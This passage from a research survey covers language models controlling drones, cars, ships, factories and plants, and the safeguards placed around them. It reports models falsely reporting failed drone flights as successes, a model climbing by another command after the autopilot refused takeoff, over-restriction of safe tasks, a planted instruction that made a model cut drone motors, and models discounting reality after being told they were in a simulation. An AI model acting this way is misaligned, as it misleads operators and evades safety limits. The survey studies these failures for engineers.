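so it handled about half of these situations correctly from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra failed to deal with 27.1% of the hazards it had correctly identified in such sequences. For both models, once they had chosen to take precautions, finding adequate ones was harder than naming the hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash's choice of the documents over the exit in the evacuation test was a comparable mistake.

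Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had more trouble identifying what was wrong. When a robot could correct its own failure, the model usually chose to have the robot try, but it misidentified the cause in 47.5% of those cases. It also chose to have the robot try in 84.9% of the situations that required a human.

An answer passes if it covers at least half of the required precautions, so an engineer who needs all of them should expect lower scores. But the right response is sometimes debatable. When three more experts independently labelled a sample, their majority vote matched the official answer in 91.7% of sequences. Cui and colleagues generated the images with a video model, and no robot carried out the decisions, so the test doesn't show how many errors would have led to an accident.

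### Too much caution and too little

The best models restricted safe tasks far more often than they let unsafe ones proceed. An unnecessary question wastes a little time in a kitchen, but it can cause an accident if a drone is running out of battery or a valve must be opened to relieve pressure in a plant. A high refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of safety in a control loop.

Several small models have the opposite problem. In the single-image tasks, Qwen3.5-4B told the robot to proceed in 64.7% of the situations that called for a refusal, a question or precautions. Engineers who choose a small model so that it can run quickly on the machine itself may therefore get one that is much less able to respond to hazards.

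Training can stop a model from proceeding when it is unsafe, but it can also make the model too cautious. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 40,000 safety examples, which raised its complete score on sequences from 13.1% to 27.4% and stopped it from proceeding in any of the unsafe sequences. However, it then restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks, up from 47.4%. It also called a human in 55.6% of the cases where the robot could have recovered by itself, up from 7.1%.

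Better input may help without this drawback. GPT-5.6 Sol's complete score was 57.4% with the whole image sequence but 43.1% with only the latest image. Engineers who shorten the input to save time should check that they keep the images that show how a hazard developed.

### Misleading surroundings

All these errors occurred without anyone trying to cause them. Attackers can cause more errors through prompt injection, using text or signs in a machine's surroundings. Researchers have shown on physical robots that people can manipulate the controlling model into harmful behaviour.

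A model can also be wrong about whether its actions have real effects. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) found that after testers told Claude models they were in a simulation, the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Plant operators who rehearse with a model on a simulated plant therefore need a physical or software barrier between the model and the real valves, because the model may not notice if someone connects it to them by mistake.

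## What happens when a language model commands a drone?

Ramos Silva and Burke's software, DroneServer, lets a language model command a drone. They used flight records to determine whether each mission succeeded, regardless of what the model reported. With 1,037 scored trials, theirs is one of the largest tests of this kind. Most tests of a model's judgement, including EmbodiSafety, score answers that no machine carries out.

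### From a sentence to a flight

Each mission begins with a paragraph of plain English, for example a request to take off to 20 metres, hold for about ten seconds and land. The model commands the drone by calling functions from DroneServer's set of 98 until it declares the mission finished. DroneServer checks each call before the autopilot carries it out. The model has no camera in these tests, so it can locate the drone only by requesting telemetry, the aircraft's own measurements of its position and condition.

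DroneServer's checks are ordinary code and add a median of 0.12 milliseconds to a call. They cover altitude, speed, command rate and a geofence, a boundary the aircraft may not cross. When the server refuses a command, it returns the rule that the command broke and a remedy. The design follows run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor limits what a complex component that engineers cannot verify can do, but nobody has formally verified this server.

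The main campaign used eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, counting Grok 4.20 twice because it flew with reasoning switched on and off. Each model attempted each of eight missions ten times on simulated aircraft running real autopilot software, five times with ArduPilot and five with PX4. This produced 863 scored trials. Another 147 simulated trials used other models or additional missions, and a further 27 trials used real drones. Ramos Silva and Burke judged each trial using a separate telemetry recorder, the server's log and a copy of the messages sent to the autopilot, none of which the model could alter.

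### Routine missions and a ten-second hold

Six of the eight missions are routine: taking off, holding and landing; flying to a point; flying a square; uploading a flight plan and flying it; flying out and returning; and changing an autopilot setting. These are the results for the eleven models:

| | ArduPilot | PX4 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of pass rates, hold time ignored | 75.9–100% | 60.0–100% |
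| Models that passed at least 90%, hold time ignored | 8 | 7 |
| Models that passed at least 90%, hold time scored | 1 | 3 |

The hold makes such a difference because one of the six missions includes it, so it affects about 5 of each model's 30 routine trials on an autopilot. A model that misjudges four of its five holds cannot reach 90% even if it does everything else perfectly.

All 110 trials of this mission passed when judged only on altitude and landing. The prompt specified a ten-second hold, but only 26 holds came within two seconds of that, and 53 lasted less than eight seconds. The holds ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds.

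The errors came from the models, not the autopilots. With no way to wait except by making another call, the models kept requesting the drone's status until they judged that the hold was over. A hold therefore lasts roughly

number of status calls × time per call.

The median time per call ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model. At those speeds, the fastest model makes about 17 calls in ten seconds and the slowest makes about three. A model that receives no clock reading has to estimate how many of its calls add up to ten seconds.

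Ramos Silva and Burke recommend adding a timestamp to every telemetry reply and a timed wait function to the server. The models would probably have done much better with these, so the result reflects the interface as much as the models. Engineers who connect a model to another machine without a wait function should expect the same problem, which would matter more if the machine had to wait for people to leave a landing site.

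On the real drones, none of nine holds came within two seconds of the requested time. In five of those flights, the prompt set a minimum time, and the model met it in all five. A minimum is easier to meet because the model can make extra calls. After landing, the model's command to switch off the motors came 1.3 to 5.0 seconds after the autopilot had already done so.

### Models small enough for a laptop

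The models in the main campaign ran in their providers' data centres. Ramos Silva and Burke also ran three models with up to 8 billion parameters on a laptop, and none passed more than two of the eight missions. One of the missions they passed was a safety mission, in which the server blocked their commands.

One possible cause of the failures was the list of functions, which filled 60% to 73% of the text these models could take in at once. To test this, the researchers had three small models fly five missions three times each with all 98 functions, with 25, and with a search tool that loads a function's description only when the model needs it. Each model flew 15 trials per setup. Gemma 4 E4B passed 2 with the full list, 8 with the short list and 5 with the search tool. Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) passed 2 with the short list and 4 with each of the other setups, while Llama 3.1 8B (2024) failed every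 trial. A shorter list may have helped Gemma, but most failures came from the models' own errors. These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to avoid network delays by putting a small general-purpose model on the drone.

### Failed flights reported as successes

Of the 1,037 trials, 124 failed, and in 62 of those the model reported that the mission had succeeded. Ramos Silva and Burke read all 62 transcripts to find out where the false reports came from.

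In five cases, the server had wrongly reported that the mission was complete, and the model repeated this. In 23 cases, the server had returned a true message that could be mistaken for a report of completion. Usually this was the word "success", which a movement function returned as soon as the autopilot accepted the command. The model took it to mean that the drone had arrived.

The same misreading also made flights fail. In 20 trials, one of the largest groups of failures, the model sent its next command without checking whether the drone had finished the last one. For example, a model that has to fly a drone 60 metres north and land it could order the landing when the drone has barely left its starting point.

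In the other 34 cases, nothing from the server supported the claim. One model's message declared the mission complete while also giving the drone's position as 1,209 metres from the launch point.

Clearer server messages, such as "command accepted, still flying" instead of "success", could prevent many of the first 28 false reports. They would not prevent the other 34, for which the operator needs a status that comes directly from the software tracking the mission.

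An operator who relied on the models' reports would still have been right most of the time, because 913 trials passed. But even if the models had reported all 913 as successes, 62 of the 975 success reports, or about 6%, would have been false. An operator who sends a drone to check that a fire door is shut would presumably want a lower error rate.

The models handled errors much better when the errors were visible to them. The server rejected at least one rule-breaking command in 27 routine trials, and the model still completed the mission in 22 of them.

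### Orders to leave the permitted zone

The instruction in one safety mission was to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the geofence. The model declined and sent no command in 48 of 110 trials, and the server blocked its attempts to comply in the other 62, so no aircraft left the geofence.

The models alone would thus have prevented fewer than half of the violations. MAVLinkMCP, the open-source program on which DroneServer is based, has no fence, and the aircraft left the permitted zone in 9 of its 30 trials.

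The 62 refusals are good evidence that the fence blocks this order, but they were all responses to much the same command. The fence is two-dimensional, so a separate limit has to control altitude. The fence also covers only commands that pass through DroneServer, so another program with its own connection to the autopilot could still send the drone out of the zone.

In the second safety mission, the model encountered a planted instruction to cut the motors. A confirmation step that passed through the model did not stop a manipulated model, which returned the confirmation code. The limits outside the model's reach held every time. Grok 4.20 cut the motors in all ten trials with reasoning switched off, each time with the drone on the ground, and refused in every trial with reasoning switched on.

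### What a model adds to a script

Ramos Silva and Burke also wrote a conventional script that calls the same functions. It passed all eight missions on ArduPilot and, after they fixed defects in the server, all 40 runs on PX4. It was faster than the models and its timing was exact. They conclude that a script is the better controller for any task fixed in advance, which includes most of their missions.

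Conventional software also did better on long flights. The model passed three of nine trials of a mission in which it had to start a survey with sixteen waypoints, supervise it and land the drone. When the script handed a different, longer survey to the server, the drone flew for 37.8 minutes and completed all 19 items, although the script lost its connection for four of those minutes. A model can also hand over a flight plan with a single call, after which the flight no longer depends on the model's supervision or network link.

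The strongest case for using a model is a mission whose instructions don't give the destination. The model had to query a map service for the nearest hospital, fly there and return, and it succeeded in 37 of 51 trials. The script was not run on this mission. A programmer could surely write one that queries a map, but someone would have to foresee the request, while the model needed only a one-sentence instruction. The operator would, however, have to accept failure in more than a quarter of flights.

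Models can also find their own way around a rejected command. On one real drone, the motors were already running and the autopilot rejected the command to take off. The model checked the flight mode and used a different movement command to climb. This was useful here, but it would be dangerous if the autopilot had rejected the command for a good reason, such as a faulty sensor. An engineer who wants a rejection to be final has to make sure it blocks every function that has the same effect.

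Ramos Silva and Burke did not test ambiguous instructions or changes of plan during a flight, the situations in which a model should have the greatest advantage.

### Real drones in a cage

The real drones weighed less than 250 grams and flew in a netted cage about 6 metres across, with a ceiling of 3 metres and a speed limit of 2 metres per second. A safety pilot held a radio switch that could stop the motors without involving the model or the server. Twenty-five of the 27 scored trials passed.

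That figure leaves out most of the attempts at the hardest instruction. Ramos Silva and Burke asked models from five providers to take off, roll an imaginary die to choose a compass direction, move one metre that way and land. All ten combinations of model and drone eventually succeeded, but they needed twenty attempts, and the 27 scored trials exclude the repeats. The drones' position error was also about a metre, so the flights show that each drone moved in the right direction but not that it moved the right distance. They show that the software works on physical aircraft, but provide little information about how it would handle wind, traffic or bystanders.

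### Scoring that changed after the flights

The pass rates are probably somewhat too high. Ramos Silva and Burke made several changes after flights, and most made passing easier. They widened the distance that counts as arrival from 15 to 20 metres, which turned three failures into passes. They raised the limits on the long mission, after which three of nine trials passed instead of one. In the hospital mission, they changed the prompt and geofence and fixed three server defects, and failures fell from 27 to 14.

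They also repeated failed and interrupted trials but, for the scored results, not successful ones. This raises a pass rate even if nothing has improved. Suppose a model passes 80% of the time and every failure gets a second chance. The recorded rate is then

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96.

The real effect must be smaller, because they repeated only some of the failures and had often fixed a genuine defect first. Of 49 PX4 trials that failed before one such fix, 22 passed the second time, 20 failed again and 7 produced no valid result. But chance clearly affects the results. When they repeated 17 PX4 trials that had passed, without scoring the repeats, three failed.

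Some errors count against the models unfairly. In 13 failed PX4 trials of the flight-plan mission, the server accepted the plan and reported that the mission had started, but the drone did not fly it. The model's plan was correct in 11 of those trials.

Ramos Silva and Burke disclose all of this and list the results before and after each change. But they designed the server, wrote the missions and the attacks on the server, and ran every test themselves. Five trials per mission are also too few to rank the models. The hold times seem the most reliable result because they come directly from the server's clock and do not depend on the scoring rules that changed.

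### Steering by camera

DroneServer's models give orders to a drone whose position the autopilot already knows. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that accept images on a different task, steering a drone towards something it can locate only by sight.

At each step, the model receives the instruction, the latest camera image and its last five actions. It can choose a point in the image and a distance to fly towards it, turn the drone, hold position to think, or declare that it has arrived. A conventional controller carries out the action. A run succeeds if the model declares arrival while the drone is close enough to the target and the target is in the camera's view.

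Each model made 160 simulated flights. In half of them the target stood still, and in the other half it moved. These are some of the results, in percent except for the times:

| Model | Median time per step | Still targets | Moving targets | Came close enough | Succeeded overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 s | 77.5 | 51.3 | 72.5 | 64.4 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 2.0 s | 55.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 57.5 |
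| GPT-5 (2025) | 1.4 s | 46.3 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 s | 52.5 | 40.0 | 51.2 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 s | 52.5 | 26.3 | 40.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.4 s | 23.8 | 18.8 | 63.1 | 21.2 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 0.6 s | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, retrained | 0.6 s | 35.0 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 31.2 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash did best with still targets, but GPT-5 and Gemini Robotics-ER 2 did better when the target moved. Park and colleagues attribute this to latency. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 5 metres in the time Gemini 3.7 Flash takes to complete one step, and about 2 metres in the time GPT-5 takes. In the example flights they illustrate, the drone had to come within 5 metres of the target to count as having arrived. The explanation fits the results of the four large commercial models, but speed alone is not enough, since Qwen3.5-27B was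 faster than all four and did much worse with moving targets.

Smaller models often reached the target without declaring it. Qwen3.5-9B came close enough in 63.1% of its flights but succeeded in 21.2%. Two of the smallest models tended to fly past the target and finish far from it. How often models declared the target after reaching it correlated closely with their scores on a separate test of following standing instructions, which suggests that the small models lost track of the rules more than of the target.

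This is the opposite of the false success reports in DroneServer, but the scoring here may hide such reports. A run counts as a success if any declaration of arrival was correct, so a model can first declare arrival in the wrong place and still succeed. The success rates therefore don't show how far an operator could trust a model's announcement that it has arrived.

Park and colleagues also retrained Cosmos3-Edge-2B, the fastest model, on drone actions derived from public images with depth measurements. Its success rate in simulation rose from zero to 31.2%, and it declared arrival in nearly every flight where it came close enough. On a real drone, it outperformed the large commercial models. A small model with the right training may therefore fly a drone better than the laptop results from DroneServer suggest, although Cosmos3-Edge-2B still failed in more than two-thirds of the simulated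 flights.

An amateur can now run such a trial with little equipment. In *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, 2026), Claude had to find a picture on the wall of a room. Claude took 5.6 seconds per decision, and a complete step, including the movement, took about 9 seconds. The drone has no obstacle sensors, so a separate program estimated distances from the camera image and blocked any move that would end within 35 centimetres of a detected obstacle. Another program compared the camera image with the picture to check any claim by Claude that it had found it. Gorpynich published videos but no success rate, so the trial shows that the set-up can work but not how often.

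### Using the model before the flight

Engineers can avoid most of these delays by having the model plan the task before the drone moves. In *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026), a language model turns an instruction into a complete list of function calls, which ordinary software then carries out one by one. The model runs again only if a call fails. The plan relies on information available at the start, so if the target moves or a new obstacle appears, the software detects the change only when a call fails. Uysal and colleagues have tried this only in simulation and report no success rates.

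The model can also write the flight software. In *Project Pilot*, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs tested whether models could program an indoor drone to find and follow a particular person. Andon Labs split this into five tasks: building a map from video, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them. The baseline was software that Andon Labs staff had written with help from coding models.

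Claude Fable 5, the best of fifteen models, reached that standard in four of the five tasks on its best run, but in only three on average over ten runs. Even its best run fell short in map-building. On a real drone, its software followed a person more closely than the standard software did. But the drone could not get from one room to another, because errors in the map carried over into the navigation, and it flew into a wall that the software had identified as a doorway.

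## How have models performed in vehicles, plants and power grids?

In systems other than drones, researchers have had language models steer a car round a car park, apply the rules for avoiding collisions at sea, assign robots to machines and regulate heaters. The time available for a decision ranges from a fraction of a second on a road to minutes in a chemical plant. Most of these trials took place in simulators, and some did not compare the model with the conventional controller it would replace.

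### A pedestrian steps into the road

*Pedestrian-Aware LLM-Driven Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Baimbetova, Yonekura and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models in a simulated car. The model reads a text description of the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrians, and picks one of five actions: carry on, turn left, turn right, speed up or slow down. A conventional motion planner carries out the choice. For comparison, the researchers trained a deep Q-network (DQN) in the same simulator. A DQN is a neural network that learns by trial and error which action works best.

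With one pedestrian, Gemma 3 1B completed 72% of 50 runs without a collision, and 96% when the software added the most similar earlier encounters to the prompt. The DQN completed 82%. With three pedestrians, the DQN instead did better than Gemma, at 92% to 88%, but the difference was only two runs.

Baimbetova and colleagues argue that the DQN drives with much thinner safety margins than Gemma. With three pedestrians, its smallest sideways gap averaged 3 centimetres, compared with 1.46 metres for Gemma. But the sideways gap also falls to zero when a car stops and lets someone walk across in front of it. The closest distance in any direction averaged 2.6 metres for the DQN and 3.0 metres for Gemma, so the DQN was not brushing past people.

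The study's most striking result came from runs with pedestrians, where the much larger Gemma 3 27B succeeded 68% of the time and a learned controller 17.7%. The controller had trained only on traffic between vehicles. A second controller, also trained without pedestrians, reached 42.8%. The result suggests that a language model copes better than a learned controller with a kind of road user it wasn't prepared for, though the model still failed in about a third of the runs.

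Gemma 3 1B took 0.118 seconds per decision on average and 1.26 seconds at most, compared with about 1.3 milliseconds for the DQN. Baimbetova and colleagues consider this latency compatible with real-time planning at low decision rates, but they don't specify a speed. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.6 metres in the average time, 17.6 metres in the longest, and 2 centimetres while the DQN decides. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the car needs about 14 metres to stop with firm braking, which leaves 0.8 seconds for a decision. The average decision would come in time, but after the slowest one the car would still be doing about 34 km/h when it reached the pedestrian.

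The average may also understate how long the model takes to generate a decision. The shortest recorded time was 0.06 milliseconds, far too short for a language model to generate anything, so some of the decisions were probably prepared in advance. A car with this planner would need a separate emergency brake that does not wait for the model.

### Models trained to drive

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) describes several earlier systems that gave models different amounts of authority in real cars. Talk2Drive turns spoken requests into settings for existing driving software. DriveVLM makes driving decisions and proposes a rough path, which a conventional planner refines. LINGO-2, which the British company Wayve tested on public roads in 2024, is a full vision-language-action model trained on driving data.

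A driving VLA typically outputs a planned path that a conventional controller then follows. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* compared such models with driving networks that use no language, on recorded journeys from four cities. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, comfort and progress:

| Model | Type | Median latency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | No language | 0.07 s | 83.4 |
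| DiffusionDrive | No language | 0.09 s | 88.1 |
| ReCogDrive-2B | VLA | 0.51 s | 90.4 |
| AutoVLA-3B | VLA | 1.25 s | 89.4 |
| Curious-VLA-3B | VLA | 4.07 s | 89.8 |

The best vision-language-action model (VLA) scores 2.3 points higher than DiffusionDrive but takes six times as long to answer. It uses a single camera, whereas DiffusionDrive uses three cameras and a laser scanner. However, the test uses recorded journeys, so a slow answer doesn't lower the score. The scoring is also fairly lenient, since a small network given the car's own motion but no images gets 65.5.

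Delay greatly affected how well the models drove. In a simulator, SimLingo, a leading VLA, collided on 80 to 90% of routes when its latency exceeded the deadline. On a full-size vehicle, the two highest-scoring candidates were too slow, and neither completed a trip. The model chosen from those that met the deadline passed four of its five trips. Additional training on local data improved its results on recordings, but the retrained version did not pass the driving check.

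Several developers have cut the delay, often by having the model write less. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reduced the delay from 361 to 48 milliseconds by no longer generating the path token by token, and the simulated driving score rose slightly. *FlashDrive* (2026) sped up a VLA with 10 billion parameters from 717 to 151 milliseconds, partly by reusing computations from the previous moment. The VLA in *AUGUstus* (2026) takes 83 milliseconds per decision on a real vehicle, during which a car at 50 km/h travels just over a metre. It is this fast only with its written explanations switched off, because one explanation takes about 4.5 seconds.

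A model that outputs a path in 83 milliseconds has not reasoned in words about the ladder in the road, so it loses part of the benefit of using a language model. *AutoMoT* (2026) tries to keep both the speed and the reasoning by updating the reasoning less often than the actions, which reduces the time per action to 37 milliseconds. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) takes a similar approach. It notes that networks without language remain strong competitors in simulated driving, so the benefits of a language model have to justify its extra delay.

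Latencies from different papers are hard to compare. *AutoMoT* lists SimLingo at 430 milliseconds, while *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* lists it at 34 milliseconds. The second figure excludes time for written reasoning, which may explain some of the gap. An engineer who chose a model from either list without timing it in the car could misjudge its latency by a factor of twelve.

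### A general-purpose model at the wheel

Ramabadran and colleagues had models steer a real Toyota Corolla round a 127-metre course of cones in a car park, at up to 3.5 metres per second, with a safety driver on board. The models had probably had no special training in driving. They requested camera images and set the steering, the speed and how long each command should last, and the car kept moving while they decided.

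Each of the four models had up to three attempts. GPT-6 Astra got 49% of the way on its first attempt and finished on its second, 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command, averaging 0.45 metres per second, about a third of walking pace. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way on its third attempt, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol never got past the first corner. Some attempts failed because the model misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on, and others because it acted on old images. No model drove nearly as well as an ordinary learner driver, and the ranking means little because there was only one course and so few attempts.

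The interface also affected the results. In earlier versions, the model drew a path. In one test, the car moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning, and the software then rejected a turn that had been valid. In the final version, a new command replaces the old one immediately, and the car brakes to a stop if a command runs out without a replacement. Stopping is a good fallback in a car park but not in the fast lane of a motorway. Commands last at least five seconds unless the model replaces them, and at top speed the car covers 17.5 metres in that time.

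Astra also often refused to drive the car, even in an empty car park, until Ramabadran and colleagues reworked the prompt and the framing of the task. In a separate test they cite, the same model refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions for a robot arm. An engineer therefore can't assume that a model will refuse only dangerous commands.

### Collision rules at sea

Ships allow more time for decisions, and their navigation rules are already written in language meant for people. In *Large Language Model-based Decision-making for COLREGs*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem had GPT-4 apply the international collision regulations to a simulated vessel travelling at 16 metres per second. Once a second, the model receives the other ship's direction and distance, the time until their closest approach, the distance between them at that point, and a risk score. It decides whether to give way or hold course.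 Conventional software steers the vessel, using control loops that run 100 times a second.

GPT-4 chose the right manoeuvre in all four encounters. Agyei and colleagues didn't compare it with a conventional decision-maker or report how long it took to answer, so it is unclear whether a real ship would get an answer every second. The prompt also contained much of the interpretation. For example, it defines a head-on encounter as one within 6 degrees of straight ahead, a definition that ordinary code can apply.

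One of the explanations is questionable. The prompt defines a situation as critical when the risk exceeds 0.75, the distance falls below 1,000 metres, the time falls below 60 seconds or the expected gap falls below 250 metres. In the encounter where the vessel had to hold its course, the values were 0.78, 407 metres, 53 seconds and 296 metres. The first three met the criteria for a critical situation, yet the model described the risk as manageable. Holding course may still have been correct, because the regulations initially require one of the two ships to do so. But a captain who relied on the explanation would have thought the situation less serious than the system's limits indicated.

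### Robots on a production line

Waseem, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs as Real-Time Controllers for Robot Operated Serial Production Line*, had GPT-4 decide which machines the mobile robots should load in a simulated factory. GPT-4 made one decision per simulated minute over an eight-hour day. The researchers compared it with three simple scheduling rules, such as "shortest job first", and with a controller trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), as the DQN was.

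On a production line with two machines and one robot, GPT-4 and the trained controller both produced about 45 units a day, compared with about 25 for the simple rules. On a line with four machines and two robots, the trained controller produced 89 units. GPT-4 produced fewer, though still more than the simple rules. It gave most of the work to one robot and often left the other at the first machine, while the trained controller had learned to share the work between them.

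GPT-4's lead over the simple rules probably comes largely from the prompt. Waseem and colleagues told the model when each machine could be loaded and in what order of priority, starting with the last machine on the line. A short program could follow the same instructions, but they did not test one. GPT-4 also sometimes returned its answer in the wrong format, which such a program would not do. Using GPT-4 does avoid training, which took about two days for the larger line, and if the factory adds a machine, someone can edit the prompt instead.

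Kernács and Hornyák (2025), in *LLM-Based Querying and Prognostic Evaluation in Industrial Control Systems*, tried a language model as a direct replacement for a rule-based controller in a simulated plant. They conclude that it can imitate some rules and respond to situations the rules don't cover, but they see limits in its response time and in how well its safety can be assured. They give no figures, so their conclusion is weak evidence on its own.

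### Keeping a heater at the right temperature

Operators often describe control rules in words. For a heated room, the rule might be to switch the heater on below 19 degrees, switch it off above 21 and otherwise leave it alone. A language model can apply that rule as written, and the operator can change it without programming. But even a model that applies the rule perfectly can only match a thermostat's performance.

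In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) gave a model a harder task on real laboratory hardware. It had to decide how much power to give two small heaters, one of them cooled by a fan, to keep their average temperature on target. A second step checked each proposal and sent poor ones back for revision. The researchers compared this setup with a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which makes corrections based on the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing.

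| Average error, in degrees | PID controller | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real heaters | 0.76 | 1.03 |
| Simulated heaters | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The model's error was about a third larger on the real heaters and three times as large in simulation, so Vyas and Mercangöz are generous in calling the performance similar. On the real heaters, the model took 34 seconds per decision on average and up to 73, partly because the temperatures kept changing while it revised its proposals.

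Delay explains only part of the gap. The simulation allowed for a fixed 30-second planning interval, and the model still did much worse than the PID controller. It made physics errors, such as ignoring the heat that escapes, and one of its forecasts for 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 degrees too high. GPT-4o, a newer model from 2024, had a simulated error of 0.82 degrees, which was larger than GPT-3.5's. Models from 2026 would presumably calculate better, but a PID controller already does this job within milliseconds and with little computation.

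### Faults in a process plant

Models are more useful when something breaks. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini (2025) and GPT-4o mini (2024), to respond to faults in two simulated plants. Conventional software detects the fault. The model chooses a target state for the plant and proposes commands or new settings to reach it. A simulation of the plant tests the proposal, and fixed rules check the result against the safety limits. If the proposal fails, the model gets the reasons and tries again. If the model runs out of attempts, a conventional fallback takes over.

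The first plant mixes liquids from several tanks. GPT-4.1 mini handled all 50 runs across five types of fault, and GPT-4o mini handled 41. The published totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60 apparently include ten runs without a fault. GPT-4o mini never left out a needed pump or valve, but it sometimes switched on extra ones. When the main pump was failing, it often started that pump as well as the bypass.

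The second plant is a chemical reactor that PID loops keep at the right temperature and level. GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o mini in 23. When deposits build up on the cooling surface, the temperature loop gradually opens the cooling valve all the way, but the reactor keeps heating up. The loop controls only that valve, so it can do nothing more. The model reduced the inflow, which generates less heat but also lowers production.

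Each call took 2 to 3 seconds, and a full recovery took about 30 to 55 seconds. Vyas and colleagues consider this acceptable for slow processes but not for systems that need a response within milliseconds. They did not test a conventional fault-handling program for comparison. They counted every use of the fallback as a failure, even if the plant kept running, so the figures understate how often the whole system would have handled the fault.

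The checks also had limits, because feedback helps a model much less when it has misunderstood the problem than when it has made a slip. When the cooling valve stuck almost shut, GPT-4.1 mini usually needed about two corrections but succeeded in all ten runs. GPT-4o mini succeeded in four, and in the other six it kept making unacceptable proposals until it ran out of attempts.

### Moving robots away from a fire

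*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system for a chemistry laboratory in Liverpool with three mobile robots. Cameras detect missing lab coats and people on the floor, and heat sensors detect fire. Two small vision-language models interpret the camera images and decide where the robots should go, since a robot with a lithium battery shouldn't be parked next to a fire. The tests used recordings from the real laboratory and simulated the robots' responses.

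The models were good at recognising trouble when they were questioned in the right way. LLaVA-Phi3 identified possible accidents with 97% accuracy when the software combined three simple questions, but with only 50% accuracy when it used a single long question. The queries took about 2 to 13 seconds.

Choosing safe positions went much worse. When LLaVA-7B received a flat map and a list of all the valid positions, it responded properly to a fire in 1 of 10 trials. In most of the failures, a robot ended up too close to the flames. When ordinary software first removed the unsafe positions from the list, the model succeeded in 9 of 10 trials. The 95% success rate that Munguia-Galeano and colleagues report for decisions depends on this filtering. Once the list is safe, the model has little left to do but assign each robot a different position on it, and a random choice without repeats would probably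 do nearly as well. The researchers call the models "not yet trustworthy for making autonomous safety-related decisions" and see more promise in using them to alert people.

### Power grids, air traffic and medical devices

The evidence is thinnest where failures could harm the most people or directly harm a patient. There seems to be no published trial in which a language model alone controlled a live power grid, directed real air traffic or dosed a patient. Work in these fields appears to consist of simulations and of tools that advise a person.

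Time limits alone would rule out language models for some of these tasks but not for others. Protective relays disconnect a damaged power line within about a tenth of a second, which is too little time for a language model. Grid operators in many markets adjust the output of power stations every five minutes. Air traffic controllers usually separate aircraft minutes in advance, but an aircraft's own collision warning system may leave the pilots less than half a minute to react. Automated insulin pumps typically adjust the dose every five minutes.

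Every model in this section can make a decision well within five minutes, so the error rate becomes the main concern. At one decision every five minutes, even a 1% error rate would mean about three wrong decisions a day. A grid operator may be able to reverse a poor setting at the next step, but insulin can't be taken back once the pump has delivered it, and it keeps working for hours.

### Where models keep up

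Models have matched conventional methods mainly on tasks where the process can wait for a decision, the options are few and the prompt states the rules. The small production line is the clearest example. These are also the easiest tasks for a programmer to automate. Vyas and Mercangöz, for example, had GPT-4o find routes through diagrams of a plant's operating states. It always found a valid route within five corrections, but the route was sometimes longer than necessary. A standard search program finds the shortest route on the first attempt.

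Language models fall behind when they have to calculate a continuous quantity, as with the heaters, or when a competing controller has learned how a current choice affects the next hour, as on the larger production line. More speed would not help in either case. Speed does matter on the road, where some vision-language-action models (VLAs) come close to the latency of conventional networks by generating almost no text.

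Language models' advantage over conventional controllers lies in situations those controllers were not built for, such as a traffic-trained network's first encounter with a pedestrian. The reactor that had to produce less to stay cool is a weaker example, because an engineer who foresaw the fault could have programmed the response. Safety checks are also weakest in these situations. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated plant can test responses only to faults that engineers have already modelled. A model would be most useful against a fault that nobody has foreseen, but a response to such a fault that passes in simulation could still fail in the real plant.

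## Can safeguards contain an unreliable model?

In several of the tests so far, simple software stopped a model's mistake from causing damage, as DroneServer's geofence did with every order to leave the permitted zone. Engineers used this approach long before language models existed, because they often had to build safe systems around parts they couldn't verify. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* describes a pump that lets patients release morphine after surgery by pressing a button, and the pump as a whole must be safe even though nobody can verify the patient.

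### A simple component to control a complex one

Sha set out the general method in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes the method as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha uses sorting to illustrate how safeguards can contain an unreliable program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove that a faster one is. They run the fast program first, with a time limit. A small verified program prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is therefore always correct, even when the fast program fails.

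Control is harder because software usually can't check whether a command is correct. No simple program can tell whether turning left is the right way to find a fire door. But software can predict where the command would take the machine, and check whether a simple controller could still recover from there. Sha calls this design the Simplex architecture. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, which in simplified notation is

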